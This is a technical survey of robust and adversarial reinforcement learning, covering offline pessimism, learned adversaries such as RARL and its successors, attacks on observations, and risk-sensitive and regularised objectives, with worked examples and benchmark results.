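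Wang, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *Minimax Optimal Adversarial Reinforcement Learning*, give an algorithm whose regret over K episodes grows like √K even when the changes are unrestricted. They also prove that the optimal policy must depend on history. The algorithm's regret is of order √((SA)^H K), and a matching lower bound shows that the exponential dependence on episode length H is unavoidable. With 10 states, 5 actions and 10 steps per episode, (SA)^H is about 10¹⁷, so the bound on average regret falls below 1 only after about 10¹⁷ episodes.

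### Pessimism in offline learning

In offline reinforcement learning, the agent has a fixed dataset and cannot gather more. Its value estimates are least reliable for actions that the data rarely include, so the optimizer's curse is strongest there. Most offline algorithms therefore lower their estimates where data are scarce. Ni, Derman and colleagues (2026), in *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism*, a study first released in December 2025, describe this pessimism as a robust MDP:

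maximise over π:  min over m in M of R(π, m)

where M is the set of models that agree with the data wherever the data provide evidence. The connection is easy to see for algorithms that subtract a penalty from the reward of a poorly covered action. If the penalty is u, the result is the same as letting an adversary lower that reward by up to u.

The SAC-N algorithm trains N value networks and uses the lowest estimate for each action. In *Epistemic Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Chenreddy and Delage (2026) prove that this is exactly equivalent to letting an adversary choose each action's value separately, anywhere between the lowest and highest estimates. This adversary chooses values instead of transition probabilities, and its uncertainty set is a box.

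A box can give a policy a lower value than any of the networks does. Suppose that one network values left at 10 and right at 2, and another values left at 2 and right at 10. Under either network, a coin toss between the two actions is worth 6. The box adversary can choose 2 for both actions, which makes the coin toss worth 2. Chenreddy and Delage also consider sets that preserve the relationship between actions. If the adversary may choose only weighted averages of the two networks' values, the coin toss is worth 6 again.

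### Averaging over models instead

The Bayesian alternative keeps the same candidate models but weights them by how probable they are given the data, and maximises the expected return. This is the average-case objective, with the posterior as the distribution μ. As in the coin-tossing example, memory helps because the agent can find out during an episode which environment it is in.

Ni and colleagues illustrate the difference with two slot machines and 100 plays. The data show that machine 0 pays out half the time, but contain nothing about machine 1. A sufficiently pessimistic agent always plays machine 0 and expects 50 payouts. A Bayesian agent can try machine 1 first. Ten trial plays would lose at most 5 expected payouts, and if machine 1 pays out 90% of the time, playing it throughout would earn 40 more payouts than playing machine 0. The trials are worthwhile only if the agent can tolerate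 the possible losses from experimenting after deployment.

The full algorithm, NEUBAY, approximates the posterior with 100 neural-network models trained on the dataset. Each imagined episode starts from a recorded history and uses one randomly chosen model throughout. It stops early if the models' predictions differ more than they do anywhere in the dataset. A policy with long-term memory learns from a mixture of real and imagined data, with no penalty for uncertainty.

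These imagined episodes often last for hundreds of steps, whereas most earlier methods kept them short to limit the build-up of model error. Ni and colleagues found that long episodes reduce overestimation. The learning target includes an estimate of all returns after the h imagined steps, which is the part most prone to overestimation. Its weight is γ^h, which shrinks as the episode gets longer. At γ = 0.99, the weight is 0.95 after 5 steps and 0.08 after 256. Lowering the disagreement limit to the 90th percentile of the dataset shortened the episodes, and the average score on the first group of tasks below fell from 80.1 to 22.5.

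They tested NEUBAY on 33 datasets of simulated robot control, with scores scaled so that 0 is random behaviour and 100 is expert behaviour.

| Benchmark | Datasets | NEUBAY | Best conservative rival |
|---|---|---|---|
| D4RL locomotion | 12 | 80.1 | 83.6 |
| NeoRL locomotion | 9 | 64.7 | 73.3 |
| D4RL Adroit (robot hand) | 6 | 21.1 | 28.1 |
| D4RL AntMaze (navigation) | 6 | 28.8 | 64.9 |

For Adroit and AntMaze, NEUBAY is compared with the best conservative method that also learns a model of the environment. NEUBAY set the highest average score on 7 datasets, 3 of them by a statistically significant margin, but the best conservative method had a higher average on every benchmark. Data coverage explains much of this pattern. NEUBAY was among the best methods on 5 of 11 low-quality datasets and 5 of 7 medium-quality ones with moderate coverage, but on only 3 of 15 with narrow coverage. The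 tests used the same environments that produced the data, so the scores measure how well each method copes with missing data, not with a changed environment.

Adding pessimism back to NEUBAY had mixed effects. A small penalty made almost no difference to the D4RL locomotion average, and the largest reduced it from 80.1 to 57.4. On one narrow dataset, hopper-medium, a penalty raised the score from 54.2 to 105.8, but the best penalty varied by dataset. Ni and colleagues chose two other settings for each dataset by checking returns in the true environment, as is common in this research. Someone with only a fixed dataset could not do that, so the scores probably overstate what NEUBAY and similarly tuned methods would achieve in practice.

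## Training an agent against a learned adversary

The methods described so far calculate the worst case by searching over next-state distributions at every state and action. This is rarely practical for a simulated robot with many continuous state variables and a neural network for a policy. Robust adversarial reinforcement learning (RARL), which Pinto and colleagues introduced in 2017, replaces the calculation with an adversary, a second neural network that learns by trial and error how to make the agent fail.

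### How RARL works

At every time step, both players observe the robot's state and act simultaneously. The agent drives the motors, while the adversary applies forces to points on the body that the designers chose in advance. The game is still zero-sum, but the adversary is now dynamic, meaning that it can choose again at every step instead of making one choice for the whole episode, as a static adversary does.

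As in Morimoto and Doya's pendulum experiment, the adversary's forces represent modelling errors. Extra friction, for example, acts like a force on the foot against the direction of motion. The designers set a maximum force, which plays the same role as the radius of an uncertainty set. RARL reduces to ordinary training when the maximum is zero. If the maximum is very high, training becomes unstable and the adversary can always stop the agent from succeeding.

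Unlike a range of fixed masses and friction coefficients, the resulting uncertainty set includes pushes that change direction from one step to the next. But pushing on a walking robot's foot does not have the same effect as slowing its motors or adding weight to its torso.

Training alternates between the two players:

1. Give both networks random initial weights.
2. Freeze the adversary, run episodes with both players acting, and update the agent several times.
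3. Freeze the agent, run new episodes, and update the adversary several times.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3.

Both players use trust region policy optimization (TRPO), a standard algorithm that limits how much each update can change a policy.

Training against a learned adversary does not guarantee the agent a minimum return. The learned adversary may be weaker than the most damaging one allowed, so the agent's return against it is only an upper bound on the worst-case value.

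### The original experiments

Pinto and colleagues tested RARL on five tasks in the physics simulator MuJoCo. For each task they trained 50 policies from different random starting points with RARL, and 50 with TRPO alone. The table gives the score of the best policy from each group when nothing disturbs the robot.

| Task | Where the adversary pushes | TRPO alone | RARL |
|---|---|---|---|
| InvertedPendulum | Centre of the pendulum | 1000 | 1000 |
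| HalfCheetah | Torso and both feet | 5093 | 5444 |
| Swimmer | Centre of the body | 358 | 354 |
| Hopper | Foot | 3614 | 3590 |
| Walker2D | Both feet | 5418 | 5854 |

RARL's best policy scored 8% higher on Walker2D and 7% higher on HalfCheetah, and about 1% lower on Swimmer and Hopper. The best of 50 runs is a poor guide to a typical run, but RARL's average over all 50 was also higher on every task except the pendulum, where the methods tied. These gains are surprising because the tests had no adversary. One likely reason is that ordinary training often fails on these tasks. Pinto and colleagues note that only a small fraction of runs on tasks like Walker2D produce a stable walk, so a method that fails less often will have a higher average.

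"Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning" (RARL) also tested robustness in two ways. The first test froze each finished agent and trained a new adversary against it. The RARL agents did better than the baseline agents, as expected, since they had trained against similar adversaries. The second test removed the adversary and changed the robot's mass, the friction, or both. The RARL agents again kept more of their return. This result is more informative for Hopper and Walker2D, because their adversaries pushed only on the feet while the test changed the mass of the torso. The robustness therefore extended somewhat beyond the disturbances in training, although the method does not guarantee this.

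The adversary's tactics were easy to interpret. When the pendulum's cart was still and the pole was tilting, the adversary pushed the pole further over. When the cart was moving fast with the pole upright, the adversary pushed in the direction of travel, so the cart had to speed up further to keep the pole from falling.

Later results were less favourable. *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning via Bounded Rationality Curricula* (Reddi, Tölle and colleagues, 2023) compared several methods, including RARL, against a baseline on 15 MuJoCo tasks. The baseline was soft actor-critic (SAC), a standard algorithm, trained without an adversary. RARL scored 10.1% higher than SAC on average under changed masses and friction, but 5.7% lower against a new adversary trained to defeat the finished agent.

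### Cycling and overfitting

Alternating training can miss the saddle point even in a simple game. Suppose the agent chooses a number θ and the adversary chooses a number ω, both between −1 and 1, and the agent's return is θω. Matching signs favor the agent, and opposite signs favor the adversary. The saddle point is θ = ω = 0.

If ω starts at 1, the agent raises θ. The adversary responds by lowering ω until it is negative, the agent then lowers θ, and the cycle repeats. With small alternating steps, the pair circles the saddle point without getting closer to it. If each player instead trains all the way to a best response, they jump between 1 and −1 forever. Whenever the designers stop training, the agent's policy is suited to the adversary's latest strategy. The problem also occurs outside toy games. Reddi and colleagues cite work by Kaiqing Zhang, Hu and Başar that found RARL unstable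 even in linear-quadratic control, one of the simplest kinds of control problem.

In the θω game, however, each player's average over a full cycle is 0, its value at the saddle point. Fictitious play uses this by training each player against the average of the other's past strategies. *Improved Robustness and Safety for Autonomous Vehicle Control with Adversarial Reinforcement Learning* (Ma, Driggs-Campbell and Kochenderfer, 2019) tested a neural-network version on a simulated car that had to keep or change lanes. The adversary could alter acceleration and steering by up to 20% of their maximum values.

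Ma and colleagues saw three problems in zero-sum training. Some agents drove too cautiously, some never recovered from early failures, and some overfitted to an adversary that consistently applied the maximum disturbance. The researchers therefore also tried giving the adversary a bonus for staying below the maximum, so the game was no longer zero-sum.

They then tested the cars with slower steering and with different distances between the axles. Most of the adversarially trained cars did worse than an ordinary one on both driving reward and collisions. The exception was trained with both fictitious play and the bonus, neither of which was enough alone. It had fewer collisions than the ordinary car and only a slightly lower reward.

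Another way to prevent overfitting is to train against a population of adversaries, as Vinitsky and colleagues proposed in 2020. An agent that exploits patterns in one adversary's behavior will then do badly against the others.

### Getting stuck away from the saddle point

Gradient training can also stop at a point that is not an equilibrium. Kamalaruban, Huang and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Reinforcement Learning via Adversarial training with Langevin Dynamics*, illustrate this with the return

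f(θ, ω) = θ²ω² − θω

where θ and ω now lie between −2 and 2. The saddle point is again θ = ω = 0, with a return of 0. The slopes that the two players follow are

∂f/∂θ = ω(2θω − 1)  and  ∂f/∂ω = θ(2θω − 1)

Both gradients are zero wherever θω = 1/2, for example at θ = 1 and ω = 1/2, where the return is −1/4. The adversary is playing a best response there, but any change in θ would raise the agent's return, and moving to θ = 0 would raise it to 0. The agent stays where it is because its gradient is zero at this minimum. Kamalaruban and colleagues prove that gradient training with very small steps always ends at such a point if it starts with θω above 1/2.

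Their remedy, Langevin dynamics, adds random noise to every update and reduces it as training goes on. The noise can move the agent out of the valley, and they prove that the pair moves towards the saddle point on average. On eight MuJoCo tasks with five runs each, the method was more robust to changes in mass and friction than two gradient methods. It also solved the inverted pendulum, on which an earlier adversarial method had failed. But ordinary training with the same noise and no adversary did about as well as gradient training against an adversary, or better, so some of the gain probably comes from the noise rather than from a better solution to the game. In Reddi and colleagues' tests, the Langevin method was 20.0% better than SAC under changed conditions but 16.6% worse against a new adversary.

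Huang, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *Robust Reinforcement Learning as a Stackelberg Game via Adaptively-Regularized Adversarial Training*, change what the agent takes into account. In a Stackelberg game, one player commits first and the other responds, which matches the order of moves in the max-min objective. If the adversary's best response to θ is ω*(θ), the agent follows the total slope

df/dθ = ∂f/∂θ + (dω*/dθ) ∂f/∂ω

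RARL uses only the first term, which treats the adversary as fixed. The second term accounts for how the adversary will react to a change in the agent's policy. Calculating it requires second derivatives, whose number grows with the square of the number of network weights. In a simulated lunar lander with delayed controls, the Stackelberg updates gave more stable training and less variable results than two simpler update rules applied to the same game.

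Anticipating the adversary does not help in the θ²ω² − θω example, though. Whenever θ is above 1/4 or below −1/4, the adversary's best response brings the return to −1/4. The agent's worst-case value is therefore constant there, so even the total slope is zero.

### Adversaries that are too strong

A walking robot must coordinate several joints to stay upright, but one hard push can knock it over. The adversary often has the easier task, and Lee and Lee (2026), in *Taming the Adversary*, note that it can finish learning before the agent does. If every episode then ends in a fall whatever the agent does, the returns give no indication of which actions are better. In a highway-merging task that Huang and colleagues studied, the adversary's car learned within about 20 iterations to block the lane completely. (Their solution partly replaces return with regret in the adversary's objective, so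 that it prefers tasks that are hard but solvable.)

**Mixing actions.** Tessler, Efroni and Mannor proposed limiting the adversary's share of the agent's own action. If the agent chooses a and the adversary chooses a′, the robot carries out

(1 − δ)a + δa′

with δ typically 0.1. In another version, the adversary's action replaces the agent's with probability δ. Both versions keep the adversary's influence small, but they can imitate only those environmental changes that a different motor command could produce. They can also be costly in ordinary conditions. On Lee and Lee's single pendulum with no disturbance, ordinary training had a cost of 0.61, compared with 4.24 for replaced actions and 8.17 for blended ones.

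**Making the adversary less rational.** Reddi and colleagues let the adversary start out almost random and become more effective as the agent improves. The adversary chooses each push with probability proportional to

exp( −J / τ )

where J is the agent's expected return after that push and τ is called the temperature. If one push would leave the agent with a return of 4 and another with 6, the adversary chooses the more harmful one 55% of the time at τ = 10, 88% of the time at τ = 1, and almost always at τ = 0.1. Their algorithm, QARL, lowers the temperature only as long as the agent's return stays above a threshold. They compared it with methods that increase the maximum force instead.

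| Method | Return against a new adversary, relative to SAC | Return under changed conditions, relative to SAC |
|---|---|---|
| RARL | −5.7% | +10.1% |
| Langevin dynamics | −16.6% | +20.0% |
| Maximum force raised on a fixed schedule | −18.0% | +11.7% |
| Maximum force raised as the agent improves | −14.7% | −3.3% |
| QARL | +4.2% | +48.7% |

QARL was the only method to beat SAC on both measures. A gentle start alone does not explain this, because both methods that increased the force also started gently. In a separate task, a four-legged robot had to reach a goal through a crosswind. The QARL agent learned to anchor itself with one leg, and it withstood winds four times as strong as those in training. The RARL agent settled on a poor policy.

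**Limiting damage per unit of disturbance.** Lee and Lee's method, CoDRA, has the adversary maximise a ratio:

(total cost to the agent) / (total squared size of the disturbance)

Doubling a push quadruples the denominator, so it raises the ratio only if the agent's cost more than quadruples. But even an undisturbed pendulum has some cost, so the pure ratio is largest when the push is almost zero. CoDRA adds 1 to the terms that scale the adversary's updates, which keeps the updates from growing without bound as the push approaches zero but still encourages gentle pushes. Lee and Lee do not claim a formal robustness guarantee.

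Each method was trained 20 times on a single and a double pendulum, then tested without the adversary under a constant sideways force. On the double pendulum with a force of 4, CoDRA had an average cost of 2.63, compared with 5.13 for RARL, the next best method. CoDRA fell in 8% of episodes, while the five main alternatives fell in 54% to 100%. With a force of 6, slightly beyond the training limit of 5, CoDRA fell in 78% of episodes and its average cost was only slightly lower than RARL's (7.29 against 8.01).

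Replacing the learned adversary with random pushes also helped on the double pendulum, but less than CoDRA did. At a force of 2, the cost was 2.54 with random pushes and 0.62 with CoDRA. When Lee and Lee changed the masses of the two links instead, the difference in average cost between the two methods was not statistically significant. On the single pendulum, CoDRA had no clear advantage. With no disturbance, its cost was 1.91, compared with 0.59 for RARL. Lee and Lee suggest that CoDRA helps most where an unrestrained adversary would do the most harm, but two pendulums are too few to establish that.

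*Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning with Risk Sensitivity and Critic Consistency Regularization* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) penalises the adversary when the robot is already close to failure, for example because its torso has dropped too low, so that the adversary attacks less strongly in risky states. On a simulated running task, this led to higher and less variable returns than treating all states alike. Attacking harder in risky states destabilised training.

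SAC trains two value networks and uses the lower estimate, just as SAC-N uses the lowest of N. Adversarial pushes make the two networks disagree more, which can make the estimate SAC uses too low. For example, if the true value is 10 and the networks estimate 6 and 14, SAC uses 6. Wu and colleagues therefore also penalise large disagreements between the networks.

**Keeping part of the return attainable.** Schott, Gherbi and colleagues (2026), in *Reward-Preserving Attacks For Robust Reinforcement Learning*, limit the adversary by what the agent could still achieve. Let N be the best return available from a state and action without an attack, and W the best available under the strongest attack. The adversary may use only attacks that leave the agent able to earn at least

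W + α(N − W)

If N is 10, W is 0 and α is 0.3, the adversary must leave the agent able to get a return of at least 3. The adversary can then attack hard in open ground, where the agent has other options, but must hold back on a narrow bridge that the agent has to cross. In a small grid world, the agent avoided the route to the goal under ordinary robust planning but reached the goal when planning with α = 0.3.

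The value of α also controls how cautious the agent is. Suppose a safer action earns L less than the alternative when there is no attack, and G more under the strongest attack. Schott and colleagues' analysis implies that the agent switches to the safer action roughly when (1 − α)G exceeds αL. This is the break-even rule from the two-route example, with 1 − α in place of the probability of ice. For those routes, L is 4 and G is 6, so the agent takes the sheltered route when α is below about 0.6.

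### Adversaries that corrupt observations

Some adversaries change only what the agent observes. For example, an attacker might add faint noise to a car's camera images or shift its GPS reading. The usual model is the state-adversarial MDP, in which the adversary replaces each true state with a false one within distance ε. The policy acts on the false state, while the rewards and transitions still depend on the true one.

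In an ordinary MDP, one policy can be optimal from every starting state. The same is true of robust MDPs with the rectangular sets described earlier, but it can fail when the adversary corrupts observations. Suppose a delivery robot may start at either of two similar junctions. A left turn is correct at the first and a right turn at the second, and a correct turn earns 1. The adversary can make either junction look like the other. Let p be the probability that the robot turns left when it sees the first junction, and q the probability that it turns left when it sees the second. Its worst-case values are

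first junction: min(p, q)    second junction: 1 − max(p, q)

These add up to at most 1. A robot that always turns left is optimal at the first junction and earns nothing at the second, and one that always turns right does the reverse. No policy is best at both, because the same observation can come from either junction. The designers must therefore specify how likely each starting state is before "the best policy" has a clear meaning.

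The example also shows how standard and adversarial policy optimisation differ. With standard training, the robot learns to follow the camera (p = 1 and q = 0), so it earns 1 without an attack and 0 under attack. If the two junctions are equally likely, adversarial training maximises the average worst-case value, (1 − |p − q|)/2. This value reaches its maximum of 1/2 when p = q, which means the robot ignores the camera. The robot then earns 1/2 on average with or without an attack. If attacks occur in a fraction k of episodes, the standard policy earns 1 − k on average, so it is better when k is below 1/2.

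For a fixed policy, finding the most damaging way to corrupt observations is itself a reinforcement learning problem. Alternating Training with Learned Adversaries (ATLA) therefore trains an agent and an attacker in turn, as RARL does. A later version, PA-ATLA, uses a more efficient attacker. *Efficient Adversarial Training without Attacking* (Liang, Sun and colleagues, 2022) points out that both methods roughly double the computation and samples required. They also share RARL's problem with guarantees, because the agent looks more robust than it is if the attacker has not learned the best attack.

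**Estimating the worst case without an attacker.** Liang and colleagues' method, WocaR-RL, works out which actions an attacker could trick the agent into taking. Standard tools for analysing neural networks can bound the policy's output over all observations within ε of the true state. The method then learns a worst-case value using the backup

Q(s, a) = E[ r + γ min Q(s′, a′) ]

where the minimum is over every action a′ that the agent could be tricked into at the next state s′. The adversary here picks the agent's worst available mistake, not the worst transition probabilities.

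The bounds may include actions that no attack could cause, so an exact calculation would give a lower bound on the worst-case value. But a neural network estimates Q, and its errors can weaken the bound. The agent trains to raise both this estimated bound and its ordinary return. It also learns to respond similarly to similar observations, especially in states where a mistake would greatly reduce its return.

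On a simulated walking task, WocaR-RL received 20% more reward than PA-ATLA under the strongest attack tested, after training with about half the samples and half the running time. The WocaR-RL agent lowered its body, while the PA-ATLA agent hopped on one leg, which Liang and colleagues suspect is a sign of overfitting to its attacker.

Schott and colleagues tested their reward-preserving method on corrupted observations in HalfCheetah, taking an agent from standard training and training it further under attack. Agents trained with one fixed attack strength did well at that strength but not at much weaker or stronger ones. Agents trained with random strengths coped with a wider range. The reward-preserving agent with α = 0.6 had higher returns than all of these agents at every attack strength tested and when there was no attack. The evidence comes from one simulated robot, with three training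 runs per setting. Schott and colleagues have not yet tested the deep-learning version against adversaries that change the dynamics.

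## Penalised adversaries, risk measures and regularisation

Most of the adversaries discussed so far have had a fixed limit, such as the radius of a ball or a maximum force. They can deviate from the nominal model without penalty up to that limit, but cannot go beyond it. Morimoto and Doya instead penalised their disturber for the size of each push. Adjusting such a penalty moves the objective continuously between average-case and worst-case planning.

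### A price on deviation

Let X be the return of a fixed policy, and p̂ its distribution under the nominal model. The adversary may replace p̂ with any distribution p, but pays 1/b for each unit of KL divergence. The payment goes to the agent, so the game is still zero-sum. The policy's penalised value is

min over p of { E_p[X] + (1/b) KL(p ‖ p̂) }

A larger b makes deviation cheaper. To solve the minimisation, define a tilted distribution that makes low returns more likely:

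p_b(x) = p̂(x) exp(−bx) / Z,  where Z = E_p̂[ exp(−bX) ]

Substituting this into the definition of KL divergence gives, for every p,

E_p[X] + (1/b) KL(p ‖ p̂) = −(1/b) log Z + (1/b) KL(p ‖ p_b)

Only the last term depends on p, and it is zero when p = p_b. The adversary therefore chooses p_b, and the penalised value is

−(1/b) log E_p̂[ exp(−bX) ]

For route A in the two-route example, with a 5% nominal chance of ice, the formula gives:

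| b | Chance of ice the adversary chooses | Penalised value of route A |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (limit) | 5% | 9.50 |
| 0.1 | 13% | 9.18 |
| 0.2 | 28% | 8.61 |
| 0.47 | 85% | 6.03 |
| 1 | 99.9% | 2.99 |
| ∞ (limit) | 100% | 0 |

Route B is worth 6 at every b, so the agent switches from A to B when b reaches about 0.47. For small b, the penalised value is roughly the mean return minus b/2 times the variance. For route A, this approximation gives 9.26 at b = 0.1, which is close to the exact value, but at b = 0.47 it gives 8.4 instead of 6.0.

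At the other extreme, as the penalty goes to zero, the value approaches the lowest return that has positive nominal probability. A KL-penalised adversary therefore still cannot use outcomes to which the nominal model assigns zero probability. In the bridge example, the penalised value never falls below 6, because the nominal model rules out the river.

A penalised policy also has a different kind of guarantee. If the true distribution is P⁰, the expected return is at least

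penalised value − (1/b) KL(P⁰ ‖ p̂)

This floor falls gradually as the true environment moves away from the nominal one, whereas the guarantee from an uncertainty set holds only inside the set. At b = 0.2, if the true chance of ice is 20%, the floor for route A is 7.9 and the actual expected return is 8. *Risk-Sensitive Optimal Control of Quantum Systems* uses the same inequality to bound a controller's cost when its model is wrong. Like a KL ball, the bound gives no protection against events that the nominal model rules out.

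### Risk aversion and distrust of the model

Control engineers know the formula as risk-sensitive control, in which the controller minimises

(1/θ) log E[ exp(θ × cost) ]

This is the same objective, with cost equal to −X and θ equal to b. *Equivalence Between Continuous-Time Risk-Sensitive Control and Rényi Divergence Minimization* (2026) explains that a positive θ penalises variance, a θ near zero gives ordinary expected cost, and a negative θ makes the controller risk-seeking. In the game, a negative b turns the adversary into an ally that incurs a penalty to raise the agent's return.

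On this reading, the controller trusts its model but is risk-averse. The economists Lars Peter Hansen and Thomas Sargent developed another, in which the decision maker is risk-neutral but fears that the model is wrong. *Dynamic Programming* (2024) shows that the two readings lead to the same calculation in sequential problems when the penalty is proportional to KL divergence. *Robust Control and Model Misspecification* (Hansen, Sargent and colleagues, 2006) also relates several zero-sum games of this type to max-min expected utility. A designer can therefore choose b based on either how much variation in return is tolerable or how wrong the model might be.

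A penalty and a hard limit can lead the adversary to the same distribution but give the agent different preferences. A KL limit of 0.56 lets the adversary raise the chance of ice from 5% to 40%, which makes routes A and B equally good. A penalty with b = 0.25 also leads it to choose about 40%. But the penalised value of route A includes the adversary's penalty, which raises it to about 8.2, so the penalised agent still prefers A. *Dynamic Models with Robust Decision Makers* (2018) makes the general point that the two kinds of agent cannot be told apart by their observed choices, but rank plans differently.

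### Conditional value at risk

Conditional value at risk (CVaR) at level α is the mean return over the worst fraction α of outcomes. At α = 1 it is the ordinary mean, and as α shrinks it approaches the lowest possible return. On route A, ice accounts for the worst 5% of outcomes. For any α of at least 5%,

CVaR = [ 0.05 × 0 + (α − 0.05) × 10 ] / α = 10 − 0.5/α

This equals 6 at α = 0.125, so an agent that considers only the worst 12.5% of outcomes is indifferent between the routes. With any smaller fraction, it takes route B.

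CVaR has a dual form that turns it into a worst case:

CVaR = min over p of E_p[X],  subject to p(x) ≤ p̂(x)/α for every x

Maximising CVaR is therefore a max-min problem. *Adversarial Diffusion for Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2025) calls the set of permitted distortions the risk envelope, which has the same form as Osogami's cap on transition probabilities. At α = 0.125, the adversary can multiply any probability by up to 8, so it can raise the chance of ice from 5% to 40%, the probability at which the two routes break even.

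In a multi-step problem, CVaR's cap applies to the probability of the whole trajectory. Chow, Tamar and colleagues (2015), in *Risk-Sensitive and Robust Decision-Making*, describe CVaR as the expected cost under worst-case modelling errors with a fixed error budget. With α = 0.125, an adversary that doubles the probabilities of three transitions along one trajectory has used the entire factor of 8. Under Osogami's cap with the same α, it could multiply a probability by 8 at every step. Because the CVaR adversary's choices at different steps constrain each other, its uncertainty set is not rectangular, and a planner has to track the remaining budget.

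CVaR is a coherent risk measure, which means it meets a set of consistency requirements. One requirement is that doubling every return doubles the measured value. Under mild technical conditions, every coherent risk measure is the lowest expected return over some fixed set of distributions, so coherence corresponds to a hard limit on the adversary. The KL-penalised value is not coherent. At b = 0.3 the agent takes route A, but if the designers double all the returns, it takes route B, as it would if they had raised b to 0.6 instead. A designer who changes the reward scale must therefore change b as well, but can keep the same α.

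Designers can also combine CVaR with uncertainty about the model, so that an adversary changes the transition probabilities and the agent then considers only the worst outcomes under the changed model. *Robust Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning with Conditional Value-at-Risk* (2024) finds that, when the adversary's budget is fixed, the combined problem reduces to a risk-sensitive one that existing algorithms can solve. For example, in a single-step problem, considering only the worst 25% of outcomes is equivalent to letting an adversary multiply any probability by up to 4. If the adversary can already double any probability, the combined limit is 2 × 4 = 8, and the result is ordinary CVaR at 12.5%.

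### When regularisation is robustness

Regularisation adds a term to the training objective that favours some policies over others. SAC, for example, maximises return plus a coefficient times the policy's entropy, a measure of how random its actions are. Eysenbach and Levine (2021), in *Maximum Entropy RL (Provably) Solves Some Robust RL Problems*, prove that this is equivalent to a max-min problem over reward functions. In a one-step version with a coefficient of 1, the adversary replaces each reward r(a) with r̃(a), subject to

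Σₐ exp( r(a) − r̃(a) ) ≤ c

The policy's worst-case reward is then its ordinary expected reward plus its entropy, minus the constant log c.

Suppose two actions have rewards of 2 and 1, and c = 2, which allows the adversary to leave both rewards unchanged. If the agent always takes the first action, the adversary can lower that action's reward to almost 1.31 by greatly raising the reward of the unused action. The entropy-regularised policy takes the first action 73% of the time and guarantees an expected reward of 1.62. The adversary's best response to this policy makes both actions worth 1.62, so the agent can't gain by changing its policy.

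This result covers errors in the reward, not in the transition probabilities. For transitions, Eysenbach and Levine prove only a lower bound on the worst-case return, and the agent must train on a different, pessimistic reward:

(1/T) log r(s, a) + entropy of the next state

where T is the length of the episode and all rewards are positive. An agent trained on the original reward does not get this guarantee. The entropy of the next state is also hard to estimate unless the environment is equally noisy everywhere. Eysenbach and Levine leave open whether the result extends to KL balls or to the disturbances in H-infinity control.

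Routes A and B have nominal expected returns of 9.5 and 6, so an entropy-regularised agent with a coefficient of 1 takes route A 97% of the time and earns an average of 0.18 on ice. Raising the coefficient moves the agent towards choosing each route half the time, which earns an average of 3 on ice, half of the 6 that route B guarantees.

Eysenbach and Levine's experiments nevertheless showed some robustness to changed dynamics. In a simulated peg-insertion task, they searched for the most harmful displacement of the hole. The entropy-regularised policy still succeeded at 1.5 and 2 cm, where the standard one did not, but both failed at larger displacements. With a large entropy coefficient, the method was also at least competitive with Tessler and colleagues' action-mixing methods when the robot's mass changed. Reddi and colleagues used SAC as their baseline, so they compared RARL and QARL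 with a method that already has some robustness.

*If MaxEnt RL is the Answer, What is the Question?* (2019) proves a converse, that for any set of reward functions, some entropy-regularised problem has a max-min policy π* as its solution. The reward in that problem is log π*(a | s), so the designers must solve the robust problem before they can write down the reward.

Derman, Men and colleagues (2023), in *Twice Regularized Markov Decision Processes*, extend the equivalence to transitions by adding a second regularisation term. If the vector of rewards at a state can move by a Euclidean distance of up to α_r, the worst case subtracts α_r‖π_s‖, where ‖π_s‖ is the length of the vector of action probabilities. This length is 1 for a deterministic policy and 0.71 for a coin toss between two actions. If the transition probabilities can also move by up to α_P, the total penalty is

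α_r ‖π_s‖ + γ α_P ‖v‖ ‖π_s‖

where v is the vector of state values. The penalty replaces the search for the worst model in every backup. On a 5 × 5 grid, Derman and colleagues evaluated a policy in 0.02 seconds with the penalty and 54.8 seconds with the search, and got the same values.

However, their convergence proof requires α_P to be below (1 − γ)/(γ√S), where S is the number of states. With γ = 0.99 and 100 states, this limit is about 0.001. In the earlier 100-state problem, an L1 error of 0.40 was still possible with 1,000 samples per state-action pair, which corresponds to a Euclidean distance of at least 0.04. Any radius the proof allows is therefore far too small to cover ordinary sampling error in that problem. The ball also contains perturbations whose entries do not sum to zero, so some of its models are not probability distributions. As a result, adding the same constant to every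 reward changes ‖v‖ and can change the chosen policy, which does not happen in a genuine robust MDP.

### Robust adversarial policy optimization

Kim and Sreenath (2026), in *Robust Adversarial Policy Optimization Under Dynamics Uncertainty*, use the penalised formula to solve a problem with a hard limit. Their method, RAPO, dates from April 2026. For a KL ball of radius ε, the lowest expected value of the next state is

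max over b ≥ 0 of { −(1/b) log E_p̂[ exp(−bV) ] − ε/b }

The best b, which RAPO calls a temperature, normally puts the tilted distribution exactly ε away from the nominal one. It differs between states and actions, and searching for it every time is slow, so RAPO trains a neural network to predict it, then corrects the prediction to fit the budget. This network only determines how heavily the agent's value targets weight bad next states, whereas RARL's adversary pushes the robot.

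Using the lowest value among the sampled next states would be simpler, but it puts all the probability on one sample. With 16 equally weighted samples, that shift has a KL divergence of log 16, or about 2.77, which exceeds most reasonable budgets.

RAPO also keeps an ensemble of simulators with different physical parameters. It gives simulator k a weight proportional to

ρ_k exp( −β h_k )

where ρ_k is its prior weight and h_k is the average estimated value of the states it leads to. With equal priors, scores of 10 and 8, and β = 1, the harsher simulator gets 88% of the weight. A second KL budget determines β.

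Kim and Sreenath present the two temperatures, b and β, as the solution to a single problem with one joint KL budget. But a single budget has only one Lagrange multiplier, so the temperatures would have to be equal. *The Uniqueness of Exponential Second-Order Expected Utility* (2026) proves that two such layers reduce to a single problem only when their parameters match. RAPO's separate budgets are still a valid way to limit the adversary, but they define a different game from the one with a joint budget.

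The theory gives little indication of how much this robustness reduces performance in ordinary conditions. Kim and Sreenath bound the gap between a policy's nominal and worst-case values by γ√(2ε)/(1 − γ)², for rewards between 0 and 1. At γ = 0.99 and ε = 0.01, the bound is 1,400, well above the highest possible return of 100.

Their experiments are more informative. In one, a simulated quadrotor carried a payload on a cable along a set path. The shifted test used a heavier payload, a longer cable and twice the range of random disturbances used in training. The comparison included proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard algorithm, with and without domain randomization, and EPOpt, which trains on the worst fraction of simulated episodes.

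| Method | Crashes, shifted conditions | Tracking error, shifted conditions (cm) | Tracking error, training conditions (cm) |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAPO | 0% | 9.4 | 7.6 |
| EPOpt | 16% | 13.9 | 9.1 |
| PPO with domain randomization | 12% | 14.6 | 7.8 |
| RARL | 25% | 15.2 | 8.4 |
| PPO | 40% | 18.2 | 7.5 |

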